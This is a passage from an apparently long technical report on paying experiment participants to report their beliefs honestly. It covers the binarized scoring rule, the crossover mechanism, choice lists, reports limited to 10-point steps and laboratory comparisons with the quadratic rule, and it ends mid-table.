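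Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, the first to use tickets in this way, was about bargaining. Over the following decade, several economists applied the idea to beliefs again. David Grether's *Financial Incentive Effects and Individual Decision-making* (1981) described one procedure, which gives the participant either a bet on the event or a lottery. Allen's method followed in 1987. In 1990, Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page paid subjects by a randomized quadratic score in an experiment on how people pool information.

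Schlag and van der Weele and, independently, Hossain and Okui generalized the method. Schlag and van der Weele's "randomization trick" compares any proper score that has a lowest and a highest value with a random draw, as the binarized rule does with the squared error. They also use it for medians and other quantiles, and for variances when the experimenter can observe the uncertain quantity twice. Hossain and Okui also asked whether the binarized scoring rule still works for people who do not maximize expected utility.

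Paying people in lottery tickets replaces an assumption about how they value money with assumptions about how they handle chances.

### A belief that behaves like a probability

Suppose a player has no idea how good their partner is, thinks the chance of having won is somewhere between 40% and 80%, and judges every option by its worst case. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Under the binarized scoring rule, the worst case is a true chance of 40% for any report above 50%, and a true chance of 80% for any report below 50%. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whatever the true chance is, and no other report guarantees as much. So this player reports 50%, and the researcher cannot distinguish them from someone who is sure that the odds are even.

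Hossain and Okui rule out such players by assuming "probabilistic sophistication", which means that the person's choices reflect a single set of probabilities that add up to 100%. Without such a set, neither the expected prediction error nor the right answer is defined.

The prize also has to be worth as much to the player after a win as after a loss. *Identification of misreported beliefs* lists this as an implicit assumption of every binarized rule, and adds that money rules assume both this and risk neutrality. The assumption is doubtful when the player already has money at stake in the contest.

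### A preference for the higher chance

Expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom: if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Many people violate this axiom in experiments, and Mark Machina's 1982 theory does not assume it. Hossain and Okui prove that the binarized scoring rule still elicits honest reports under Machina's theory, provided that the person always prefers more money to less.

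When only two payments are possible, reports differ only in the overall chance of the prize, and the honest report gives the highest chance. Anyone who prefers a larger chance of the same prize to a smaller one will therefore report honestly, whatever their other preferences.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, needs more care. People in this theory judge results as gains or losses and replace each probability *q* by a decision weight *w*(*q*), which rises with *q* but need not equal it. In the form that Hossain and Okui use, a report that gives an overall chance *q* of the prize is worth

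*w*(*q*) *u*(prize) + *w*(1 − *q*) *u*(no prize).

Hossain and Okui prove that honesty is best if *u*(prize) is positive and *u*(no prize) is zero or negative. A larger *q* then raises the first term and cannot lower the second, because it puts less weight on a utility that is zero or negative.

With a consolation payment, raising the chance of the prize increases one term and decreases the other. Suppose the prize is 2,000 won and the consolation 1,000, with utilities of 2 and 1, and the decision weight is the square root of the probability. The value of a chance *q* of the prize is then 2√*q* + √(1 − *q*), which is 2 when the prize is certain but 2.24 when its chance is 80%. The weights add up to more than one, so this person prefers a mixture to the better payment for sure. A player who is certain of having won could report 100% and get the prize for certain, but would instead report about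 55%, which lowers the chance of the prize to 80%.

This is a strange preference, and later rank-dependent theories exclude it by making the two weights add up to one. Schlag and colleagues cite proofs that the lottery version of the quadratic rule works under those theories. The precaution is easy to take in any case. The Korean experiment, which paid nothing to those who missed the prize, and Hossain and Okui's experiment in Japan, which took 200 yen from them, both satisfy the condition.

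### Reducing two chances to one

Both extensions assume that the player first works out the overall chance of the prize and then distorts it. But the instructions don't show an overall chance. A player who reports 80% faces a 96% chance of the prize if they won the contest and a 36% chance if they lost. To compare this with another report, they have to multiply each chance by how likely they think that outcome is, then add the results. If they believe they have an 80% chance of having won, the overall chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%.

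A compound lottery is a lottery whose outcomes are themselves lotteries. Reduction of compound lotteries means treating one as a single lottery with the same overall chance of each prize. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy calls the version needed here "subjective-objective reduction", because the player's chance of winning the contest is a subjective judgment, while the computer's draw has known odds.

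The table compares a player who reduces with one who doesn't. Both hold a belief of 80% and apply a square root to chances. The player who reduces takes the square root of the overall chance. The other takes the square root of the chance in each case, then averages the two results with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Report | Chance after a win | Chance after a loss | Square root of the overall chance | Average of the two square roots |
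|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| 74% | 93% | 45% | 0.915 | 0.907 |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 0.911 | 0.883 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.894 | 0.800 |

The player who distorts the overall chance reports 80%. The player who distorts each chance separately reports 74% (0.737 before rounding), the same as the risk-averse player under the quadratic rule, because the formula is the same. The square root now describes how the player feels about a 96% or 36% chance, rather than about 96 or 36 units of money. So center bias can return in full under the binarized scoring rule, even in someone who isn't risk-averse over money.

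The direction of the misreport depends on how the person distorts chances. A player who squares each chance before averaging, which makes any uncertain chance of winning seem smaller than it is, does best by tripling their belief and subtracting 100 percentage points. A belief of 60% becomes a report of 80%, and any belief of two thirds or more becomes 100%. If reports bunch near 50% or near the ends of the scale, a researcher can't tell from the reports alone whether beliefs or distortions caused the bunching.

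Wilson and Vespa's two-draw version has the same two stages, so it has the same weakness. Healy also proves that this family of rules must assume reduction. The experimenter can rescale the squared error and shift the chance of the prize in each state, and honesty stays optimal for people who reduce. Someone who doesn't reduce may report honestly under one of these variants by luck, but only people who reduce will do so under all of them. Healy describes the experimental evidence on reduction as "pretty negative" outside scoring rules and better within them.

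### The crossover mechanism

The player could avoid this averaging if each possible payment were a plain bet, as in Grether's procedure. The procedure is also known as reservation probabilities or matching probabilities, among other names, and this report uses the name "crossover mechanism". Schlag and colleagues trace it to a 1973 paper by Wesley Ducharme and Michael Donnell. Edi Karni analyzed it formally in 2009.

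The player reports a probability *x* of having won. The computer then draws a chance between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. If the drawn chance is below *x*, the player gets ₩2,000 only if they won the contest. If it is above *x*, the player has the drawn chance of getting ₩2,000, whether or not they won the contest.

Suppose a player who believes their chance of winning is 80% reports 80%, and the computer draws 90%. They receive a lottery with a 90% chance of the prize, which they prefer to a bet on the contest. If they had reported 95%, the same draw would have left them with the bet, which they believe gives them an 80% chance. Reporting 95% leaves them worse off whenever the draw falls between 80% and 95%, and makes no difference otherwise. Understating can also leave them worse off. If they report 60% and the draw is 70%, they get a 70% lottery instead of the 80% bet.

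So honesty is best for each possible draw, and the player never has to average a 96% chance with a 36% one. They only have to compare a bet on the contest with a lottery for the same prize, and avoid any plan that is worse for some draws and better for none. Economists call this last requirement statewise dominance, or monotonicity.

A player who does calculate the overall chance will reach the same conclusion. The draw is below the report with probability *x*, which gives a chance *p* of the prize. It is above the report with probability 1 − *x*, and the average chance is then (1 + *x*)/2. Altogether,

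chance = *xp* + (1 − *x*²)/2 = (1 + *p*²)/2 − (*x* − *p*)²/2.

The final term is half as large as under the binarized scoring rule. A misreport of 10 points therefore lowers the chance of the prize by half a percentage point. With a 2,000 won prize, that is an average loss of 10 won, compared with 20 won under the binarized rule. Savage's picture shows why the loss is halved. A player who reports 0% always receives the lottery, so the chance of the prize is the same after a win as after a loss, and the curve's slope is 0. A player who reports 100% always receives the bet, so the slope is 1. The binarized rule's slope covers twice that range.

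#### What the crossover point measures

In this mechanism, the player reports the chance at which they would find the lottery and the bet on the contest equally good. For most players this chance equals their belief, but not for the player who takes square roots of known chances. If a sure prize is worth 1, this player values the bet at 0.8, because they take their own 80% belief at face value, and values a lottery with chance *c* at √*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 64%, so the player reports 64%, which is further from 80% than the 74% they would report under the binarized scoring rule.

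Whether this is a failure depends on how belief is defined. Healy defines having a belief of *p* as being indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize with probability *p*. By that definition, the player's belief is 64%, so the crossover mechanism got it right and the binarized rule got it wrong. Someone who defines belief as the weight the player puts on having won will conclude the opposite. A 64% could then come from doubt about the contest or from a liking for known odds, and the mechanism cannot separate them.

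### Choice lists

Participants often find the crossover mechanism hard to follow. In it, a draw decides which of two further gambles they get. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends showing the mechanism as a list of simple choices. Adapted to the contest, the list has 100 rows like these.

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
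| 1 | 2,000 won if you won the contest | 1% chance of 2,000 won |
| 2 | 2,000 won if you won the contest | 2% chance of 2,000 won |
| … | … | … |
| 99 | 2,000 won if you won the contest | 99% chance of 2,000 won |
| 100 | 2,000 won if you won the contest | 100% chance of 2,000 won |

The player picks A or B in every row, and the computer selects one row at random and carries out that choice. A player who thinks their chance of winning is 80% picks A up to about row 80 and B after that. If the computer selects row 47, this player gets the bet on the contest, which pays 2,000 won if they were the winner. To save time, the experimenter can ask only for the row where the player would switch and then fill in the other rows for them, which turns the list back into the crossover mechanism.

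The argument for honesty is that lying in one row changes nothing if the computer picks another row, and gives the player the option they like less if it picks that one. Healy, Yaron Azrieli and Christopher Chambers proved in 2018 that monotonicity is enough to make honest choices best on any list of this kind, without assuming expected utility. But if the options are lotteries, monotonicity and reduction of compound lotteries together imply expected utility, so a researcher who believes in reduction but not in expected utility can't use this result to justify trusting lists. This is less worrying for a list with a single prize, since a player who reduces everything to an overall chance of winning also does best by being honest.

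Filling in a hundred rows is tedious, so *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu* (Holt and Smith, 2016) uses a two-stage menu to find a precise switching point. The experimenter can also make some rows more likely to be drawn, for example those where they expect most players to switch, so that a given mistake there lowers a player's chance of winning by more.

Hossain and Okui objected that Karni's mechanism is more complicated than theirs and hard to extend beyond probabilities. Healy's lists address part of this objection. To find the median number of tables that a player thinks their partner solved, each row offers a choice between 2,000 won if the partner solved at least a given number of tables and a 50% chance of 2,000 won. The number rises from row to row, and the player switches from the first option to the second at their median. A list for the mean is also possible,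 but it requires the player to treat an uncertain chance as equal to its average, which is close to the assumption the list was supposed to avoid.

### Which rule assumes least

According to Healy, a choice list assumes less about the person than the binarized scoring rule does. Anyone who would report honestly under every rescaled version of the binarized rule would also answer a choice list honestly, whatever the chance that each row is picked for payment. The converse is false, because the square-root player gives their true switching point on a list but a different number under the binarized rule.

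*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists*, a recent theoretical paper, works out what a list of pairwise choices between bets can reveal about someone's probabilities. It concludes that, for several known lists, no other method can obtain the same information under weaker assumptions. Under broad conditions, lists need assumptions equivalent to or weaker than those scoring rules need.

This ranking compares only assumptions. A researcher choosing a method also has to consider the size of the incentive, which for the same prize is half as large on an evenly drawn list as under the binarized rule. A player who reduces compound lotteries reasonably well but is too tired to care about 10 won may give a better answer under the binarized rule. The way the list is displayed also matters. In an experiment by Alexander Brown and Healy, people answered honestly when each row appeared on its own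 screen but not when all the rows appeared on one.

Some people like betting on themselves, which can also lead them to overstate their chance of winning a contest. A higher report makes their payment more likely to depend on their own performance and less likely to depend on a computer's draw. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, estimate that this preference raised subjects' reports about themselves under the matching method by 18%.

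## Reports limited to steps of 10 percentage points

In the results so far, the player could report any probability from 0% to 100%. Choi and colleagues accepted only eleven answers: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A player who believes they have a 73% chance of having won can't report that number.

The best allowed report is the one closest to the player's belief, because a report *x* lowers the chance of the prize by (*x* − *p*)² compared with reporting the belief *p* itself. If the belief is 73%, reporting 70% lowers the chance by 0.09 percentage points and reporting 80% lowers it by 0.49. If the belief is 75%, both reports lower it by 0.25, so the player has no reason to prefer either.

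An honest participant who can report only multiples of 10% chooses the one nearest their belief, so a report of 70% means a belief between 65% and 75%. Reports of 0% and 100% cover only five points each, because beliefs can't go below 0% or above 100%. A participant who reports 100% may still think there is a 4% chance that they lost. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, interpret rounded weather forecasts in the same way, with a 20% chance of rain meaning any chance from 15% to 25%.

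The nearest-point result also follows from Savage's picture, in which each report is a straight line showing the chance of winning at each belief *p*, and the player wants the highest line at their own belief. The line for a report of 70% is 0.51 + 0.40*p*, and the line for 80% is 0.36 + 0.60*p*. They cross at *p* = 0.75. With only eleven lines, the smooth bowl-shaped curve becomes eleven straight pieces that meet at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95%. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove a general version, in which the curve has to be straight across any group of beliefs that share a best answer.

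Healy teaches the rule by building up this chain. He starts with two bets, one on the event and one against it. The choice between them shows only whether a person's belief is above or below 50%. Then he adds a third option that gives a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens, which people choose if their belief is between 25% and 75%. Each further option divides the beliefs into narrower ranges.

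### What the grid costs the player

Rounding to the nearest allowed report lowers a player's chance of winning by at most 0.05², or 0.25 percentage points. With a prize of 2,000 won, that is an expected loss of 5 won. If beliefs are spread evenly, the distance to the nearest allowed report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 percentage points, so the average squared distance is a third of the maximum. The average loss is therefore about 0.08 percentage points, or less than 2 won.

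The grid also makes a careless answer more expensive. On a scale of single percentage points, an answer that is one point off costs 0.2 won. On the ten-point grid, the smallest mistake is to pick the second-nearest answer instead of the nearest. If beliefs are evenly spread, this lowers the chance of the prize by half a percentage point on average, which costs 10 won. That is only about one US cent, but it is fifty times as much as on the finer scale.

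Limiting reports to a grid can hide a small distortion at some beliefs and enlarge it at others. On a continuous scale, the player who doesn't reduce compound lotteries and applies a square root to each chance shades beliefs of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% towards 50% by about 2 to 7 points. On the grid, the same player reports 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The first two reports match the player's beliefs, and the last two are 10 points too low. A researcher who tested only induced probabilities of 60% and 70% would find no center bias in this player.

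### Other scoring rules switch in other places

The switch comes halfway between two reports because the rule uses squared error. The table compares squared error with two other strictly proper rules, showing for each the belief at which a player should move from the lower report to the higher one. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log *x* if the event happens and −log(1 − *x*) if it does not. The spherical score gives *x* if the event happens and 1 − *x* if it does not, divided either way by the square root of *x*² + (1 − *x*)².

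| Reports | Squared error | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 55% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 60% and 70% | 65% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| 70% and 80% | 75% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 80% and 90% | 85% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| 90% and 100% | 95% | only at certainty | 94.8% |

For example, under the logarithmic score, moving from 80% to 90% reduces the loss by log(0.9/0.8) = 0.118 if the event happens and increases it by log(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 if it does not. These changes balance in expectation when 0.118*p* = 0.693(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.855.

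In the middle of the scale, these differences are too small to matter. The problem is at the ends. A report of 100% followed by a loss costs an infinite amount under the logarithmic score, so nobody with the slightest doubt will choose it. A report of 90% then covers every belief from 85.5% up to the edge of certainty. (An experimenter who removed 0% and 100% from the grid would at least have a largest possible loss, about 2.3, and could then compare the logarithmic loss with a random draw, as the binarized rule does with the squared error.)

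The lines for two reports cross at a weighted average of the beliefs between them, with each belief weighted by how sharply Savage's curve bends there. The quadratic rule's curve bends equally everywhere, so its lines cross at the midpoint. The logarithmic rule's curve bends more sharply towards 0% and 100%, so its lines cross further from 50% than the midpoint, while the spherical rule's curve bends most at 50%, so its lines cross closer to 50%.

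Healy gives a theorem that rescaled quadratic rules are the only proper rules for which the best answer on an evenly spaced grid is always the point nearest to the person's belief. This has to be read as a requirement on grids of every fineness, because on a single grid an experimenter can set the payment for each answer separately, and many different payment tables make the nearest point the best answer.

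### Any multiple-choice question about a chance

With only eleven allowed reports, the question becomes multiple-choice. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out when payments can make the truthful answer the best one. Their respondent picks exactly one answer about an uncertain event, and the payment depends on that answer and on what happens.

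With a yes-or-no event, each answer has to cover a single interval of beliefs. If one answer is best for someone who believes 60% and for someone who believes 80%, no other answer can be better at 70%, because the expected score of every answer is a linear function of the belief. So no payments could elicit truthful answers to "Is your chance close to 50%, or far from it?", because "far from it" covers both ends of the scale but not the middle. Splitting "far from it" into "much lower" and "much higher" solves the problem.

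Lambert and Shoham found that when an event has three or more possible outcomes, the regions must form a power diagram. Each answer has a center, and each belief goes to the answer with the smallest squared distance to its center, after subtracting a fixed allowance that can differ between answers. Lambert's abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* describes this as a stronger condition than having regions without dents or gaps. When a player can only win or lose, any division into intervals meets the condition.

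Mitchell and Ferro derive the payments for the yes-or-no case. For people to switch from one answer to the next at a belief *a*, someone with exactly that belief must be indifferent between the two answers. The gain from choosing the higher answer after a win, multiplied by *a*, must therefore equal the reduction after a loss, multiplied by 1 − *a*. At a switch point of 75%, the reduction must be three times the gain. The binarized rule meets this condition, because moving from 70% to 80% raises the chance of the prize from 91% to 96% after a win and lowers it from 51% to 36% after a loss.

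Only the ratio of gain to loss is fixed at each step, so the experimenter can choose how large to make them. If the choice between 90% and 100% matters most to the study, the gain and loss can be larger at that step. With a single fixed prize, they must then be smaller at other steps.

#### Uneven intervals

An experimenter might want uneven intervals, for instance to separate very confident players from merely confident ones. Mitchell and Ferro prove that applying the squared error to each interval's midpoint is proper only when all the intervals have the same width. Suppose the answers are 0–50%, 50–90% and 90–100%, scored as reports of 25%, 70% and 95%. The top answer then beats the middle one for any belief above 82.5%, which is halfway between 70% and 95%, so a player who believes 85% does best by claiming to be above 90%.

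They also give a repair, which is to set the error for an interval from *a* to *b* at (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if the event happens and *ab* if it does not. For the interval from 50% to 90%, the errors are 0.05 and 0.45. For the one from 90% to 100%, they are 0 and 0.9. At a belief of 90%, both intervals have an expected error of 0.09, so players switch between them at 90%, as they should. These errors always lie between 0 and 1, so the binarized rule can use them in place of the squared error.

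Mitchell and Ferro estimated how much midpoint scoring would matter in practice, using exact rain forecasts from the British and Australian weather services. They calculated which interval a score-maximizing forecaster would choose from each service's own uneven list. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, the best choice was a neighboring interval instead of the one containing the exact forecast in 5% of cases at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% at Perth Airport. The forecasters' measured skill hardly changed. These calculations assume ideal forecasters, but they suggest that a researcher could use midpoint scoring without noticing a problem in the average scores.

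The end intervals of the eleven-answer grid are also half as wide as the others. These intervals are correct because the rule scores the end answers as 0% and 100%. Scoring them at their midpoints, 2.5% and 97.5%, would move the last switch between best answers from 95% to 93.75%.

### Two ten-sided dice

The field version of Wilson and Vespa's rule uses the same eleven answers. Their example asks people how likely it is that last month's unemployment rate was higher than a year earlier. Respondents circle one of eleven intervals, numbered 0 (0–5%), 1 (5–15%), and so on up to 10 (95–100%). Later, the interviewer rolls two ten-sided dice numbered 1 to 10. If unemployment was higher, the respondent wins $5 when the circled number is greater than or equal to at least one die. If it was lower, the respondent wins when the circled number is smaller than at least one die.

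Suppose someone believes the chance is 70% and circles 7. If unemployment rose, they miss the prize only when both dice show 8, 9 or 10, a probability of 0.3² = 9%. If it fell, they miss only when both dice show 7 or less, a probability of 0.7² = 49%. Their chances of the prize are therefore 91% and 51%, the same as for a report of 70% under the binarized rule.

Ties matter here because a die often shows the circled number, whereas two unlimited decimals almost never coincide. In Wilson and Vespa's rule, a tie wins only if the event happened. This asymmetry is necessary because each face of the die stands for a ten-point range of the original random draw. A 7 stands for a draw between 60 and 70, which is below a report of 70%, so the rule has to treat it as below the report whether or not the event happened.

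Suppose the experimenter simplified the instructions by saying that a tie never wins. Someone who believes the chance is 70% should then circle the interval from 75% to 85%, because number 8 gives them a 74.5% chance of the prize and number 7 gives them 74.1%. Nobody would circle number 1, because it can't beat either die when the event happens and does slightly worse than number 0 when it doesn't. If ties always won, nobody would circle number 0. Even a person who thought the chance was 1% would do better by circling 5–15%.

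Many ten-sided dice have faces from 0 to 9, and the interviewer has to read the 0 as a 10. Reading it as zero shifts the whole scale, so circling 7 would give chances of 96% and 36%, which belong to a report of 80%. A person who believes 70% would then do best to circle 6.

The event can also end in a tie. Wilson and Vespa's sample instructions cover only a higher or a lower unemployment rate, but published rates are rounded, so an unchanged rate is quite possible. An experimenter should ask whether the rate was higher or not, or announce in advance what happens if it is the same.

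The number of faces determines the grid. With *N* faces, the switches come at 1/(2*N*), 3/(2*N*), 5/(2*N*) and so on, and Wilson and Vespa show that no other division makes truthful answers best. Two six-sided dice give seven intervals, the inner five about 17 points wide. Twenty-sided dice would give steps of five points. In each case the interviewer can truthfully tell people that their chance of winning is highest if they circle the interval that contains their belief.

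### Do people have finer beliefs to report?

The usual argument for a coarse grid is that it's easier for respondents. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that asked people how likely they were to live to certain ages. Respondents put up to ten beans on a plate, using more beans for a higher chance. Ten beans limited answers to steps of 10 percentage points, which the researchers accepted to spare people effort. This part of the survey took five minutes on average, including training questions about probability. The survey didn't pay for accuracy, so it shows only that the format is workable.

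People also round on their own. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found strong evidence of rounding in percent-chance answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Australians surveyed for *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* answered on a slider from 0% to 100%, and their answers still bunched at 0%, 50% and 100% and at multiples of 5 and 10.

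The grid loses information because not everyone rounds to the nearest ten. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied answers to the same American survey between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Respondents also chose 25% and 75% more often than other numbers ending in 5. Each person's rounding habits were fairly stable from one wave of the survey to the next.

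A ten-point grid discards detail near 0% and 100%, where many people would have supplied it. It also handles the popular answers of 25% and 75% badly, because they lie exactly on switch points. A player who thinks of their chance as "three in four" does equally well by reporting 70% or 80%, so a researcher may find a ten-point difference between two players who hold the same belief.

These surveys didn't pay for accuracy. Drobot and colleagues found that people rounded their inflation forecasts less when money depended on the forecasts, so paid participants may be able to give more precise reports than unpaid ones. But the binarized rule gives them little reason to do so, because rounding barely lowers their chance of winning.

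#### Beliefs that are ranges

Some people round because they have no exact number in mind. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) raises a concern about gross rounding, in which a person gives a single number when only a wide interval would be meaningful. A researcher who reads such a person's "50%" as exactly 50% overstates the precision of the answer.

Coarse answers can make reporting easier for a player who has only a range in mind for their chance of having won. Suppose the range is 68% to 74%. On the 10-point grid, 70% is the best report for every belief in that range, so the player needn't narrow it down. On a scale of single points, each number from 68 to 74 is best for some belief in the range, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. The grid doesn't always help this much. A range from 72% to 78% includes 75%, where the best report switches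 from 70% to 80%, and a range from 50% to 70% still leaves three possible reports.

An experimenter could ask for the range itself. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, review earlier proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can be strictly proper for range forecasts. They instead tell the forecaster something about how the decision-maker will combine the probabilities in the range, for example by averaging them or by preparing for the worst one, and randomize over those methods. This is much more demanding for participants than choosing from eleven numbers. A grid report of 70% can't express how unsure someone is about their own probability, because the interval from 65% to 75% is only the set of exact beliefs for which 70% is the best answer.

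### What the researcher loses

Rounding loses information most clearly at the ends of the scale. Beliefs of 95.5% and 99.9% both become 100%, although the second player thinks losing is 45 times less likely than the first does. Reports at the ends are also too extreme on average. If beliefs between 95% and 100% are evenly spread, the people who report 100% believe 97.5% on average. In a group where three in ten people report 100%, this raises the group's average report by 0.75 points. That wouldn't change the 18-point gap between refugees and southerners that Choi and colleagues found, but it is almost a fifth of the 4 points by which southerners underestimated their own chances.

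Small changes in belief are harder to detect. Suppose information raises everyone's belief by 3 points. If beliefs are evenly spread, 30% of people will cross a switch point and raise their report by 10 points, and the rest won't change theirs, so the average report correctly rises by 3 points. If beliefs are clustered, the average may rise by more or less than that. For example, groups told that the chance is 70% and 73% should give identical reports, while the reports of groups told 74% and 77% should differ by 10 points. Experiments with induced probabilities can avoid this problem by using only multiples of 10%.

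Rounding reports to the nearest ten makes comparisons of group averages slightly less precise, though careless answers probably reduce precision far more. Rounding adds about 8 squared percentage points to the variance of the reports. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, their variance is 400, so the researcher needs about 2% more participants to measure an average equally well.

Rounding to the grid need not bias regressions that use reported beliefs to explain behavior, such as who enters a contest. If beliefs are evenly spread within each rounding interval, people who report 70% believe 70% on average, so a linear regression recovers the right slope. Random noise in reports, by contrast, normally makes the estimated effect too small. Rounding can still cause bias where beliefs cluster away from the grid point, and at the lowest and highest reports, which are more extreme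 than the average belief of the people who give them.

Choi and colleagues deal with measurement error in reported beliefs by using the random bonus as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that shifts beliefs but is unrelated to reporting errors. Because the bonus was random, careless answers should be equally common at every bonus. But rounding up to 100% may be more common at large bonuses, because participants with large bonuses are more likely to be nearly certain of winning. If a large bonus raises the share of people reporting 100% by 40 percentage points, it raises the average report by about one percentage point more than the average belief. This bias is small compared with the error from careless answers, which the instrument removes.

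The best evidence on whether finer probabilities carry real information comes from forecasting. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events and found that rounding them to match common verbal expressions, such as those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. This suggests that the finer detail was informative. But verbal categories are often wider than ten points, and the forecasters were in a tournament and had time to research their answers. A participant guessing whether they counted more zeros than a stranger has much less information on which to base a precise probability.

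An experimenter who wants more detail only at the ends could add answers such as 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% to the grid. The best report is still the one nearest the player's belief, because that result doesn't require even spacing. With reports of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the best report changes at beliefs of 92.5%, 97% and 99.5%. But a player who believes 99% and reports 100% lowers their chance of winning by only 0.01 percentage points, worth 0.2 won, so the accuracy of the extra answers would depend almost entirely on the player's willingness to be careful.

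Healy's lecture slides, updated in March 2026, survey experiments on eliciting beliefs and list none that compares a coarse grid with a fine one under the binarized rule. Researchers can round answers given on a fine scale to see how much the results change, but rounding doesn't show whether people would have thought differently, or made less effort, if they had seen only eleven numbers.

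## Experiments that compare the rule with other ways of paying

Researchers have seldom compared coarse grids with fine ones, but several have compared the binarized rule with other payment rules. They usually use induced probabilities, where the experimenter typically tells subjects how many balls of each color an urn holds and asks for the chance of drawing a red one.

When people know what is in an urn, researchers can measure how far each report is from the honest answer, but the hardest part of the task is gone. People only have to copy down a number, whereas a player who has just raced a stranger to count zeros has to turn a vague impression into one. So urn experiments can show whether a payment rule leads people to misreport a probability they already know, but not whether it makes them think harder about one they have to work out.

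With urns, the theory predicts center bias among risk-averse people under the quadratic rule and honest reports under the binarized rule.

### Hossain and Okui's urns

Hossain and Okui tested this prediction on 153 students at Hokkaido University. A computerized urn held 100 red, blue and black balls in announced proportions. Students entered a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the drawn ball would be a certain color or, in some rounds, that it would not be. After each of ten unpaid practice rounds, they saw what they would have earned under each rule. Then they answered one paid question under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule, in random order. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 yen times the prediction error (the squared distance between the report and the result), so an honest report earned the same on average under either rule.

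In the 2010 version of the paper, the squared distance between the report and the true probability averaged 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule. If the rules worked equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The square roots of these averages are about 10 and 13 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from a small number of students, because squaring gives a lot of weight to answers far from the true probability, and the squared distances varied twice as much under the quadratic rule.

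Hossain and Okui also fitted a straight line to the reports under each rule. These are the average reports that the two lines imply.

| True probability | Binarized rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 30.1% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 50.3% |
| 70% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| 90% | 85.3% | 83.9% |

The binarized rule did much better at 10% but hardly better from 70% up. Risk aversion should distort reports equally on both sides of 50%, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the rule would have less advantage in a contest where most players thought they had probably won.

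Reports under the binarized rule were not honest on average either. Hossain and Okui reject honest reporting under both rules (p = 0.012 for the binarized rule). Under the binarized rule, reports rose by an average of 0.92 points for each one-point increase in the true probability, whereas honest reports would rise by exactly 1. The whole group may have misreported slightly, or one student in twelve may have answered at random while the rest reported the true probability.

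The evidence on risk aversion fits the theory better. Before the urn questions, students stated the sure sum they would accept in place of each of five lotteries. Hossain and Okui measured risk aversion by counting how often that sum was no more than the lottery's expected value. Under the quadratic rule, the reports of students with higher counts responded less to the true probability, but the count made no detectable difference under the binarized rule.

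#### Which answers they left out

The 153 students gave at most 306 paid answers, and Hossain and Okui analyzed 276 after excluding missing and "abnormal" ones. They found no sign that abnormal answers were more common under one rule than the other, and other definitions of "abnormal" gave similar results.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, describe the criteria for excluding reports in the version published in 2013. Hossain and Okui dropped a report if it was more than 20 points from the true probability and did not lie between that probability and 50%. They also dropped the least accurate 5% of answers. If the true probability is 80%, a report of 55% passes the first test because it lies between 50% and 80%, but a report of 20% fails. Many students who reported 20% had probably given the chance of the opposite event.

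These exclusions make sense for studying the effect of risk aversion, which pulls reports towards 50%, because they remove much of the confusion unrelated to it. But they also make both rules look more accurate than they were, so the typical error of 10 points under the binarized rule is probably an underestimate.

Another concern is that each student learned both rules together and then used both, which may have made it easy to guess that the experimenters were comparing them. Experiments that elicit beliefs normally use only one rule.

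### Separate groups under each rule

Erkal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a design that avoids this problem. They recruited 120 people at the University of Melbourne and randomly assigned half to start with each rule. Subjects saw urns with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 red balls out of 100, in random order, and reported the chance of drawing a red ball from each. The top payment was 200 experimental units, worth 20 Australian dollars. Subjects could try out reports on an on-screen calculator for 60 seconds. They later switched to the other rule, but the main comparison uses only their answers from before the switch. Erkal and colleagues excluded no answers.

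To measure risk attitudes, the experimenters offered nine choices between a sure 50 units and a chance of winning 100 units, with the chance rising from 10% to 90%. A risk-neutral person should take the gamble four times, when the chance is 60% or more. The experimenters classified anyone who took it less often as risk-averse and anyone who took it more often as risk-loving.

The table leaves out the urn with 50 red balls, for which both rules should give the same answer whatever a person's attitude to risk. All figures are in percentage points.

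| Subjects | Average error, binarized | Average error, quadratic | Average distance from 50%, binarized | Average distance from 50%, quadratic |
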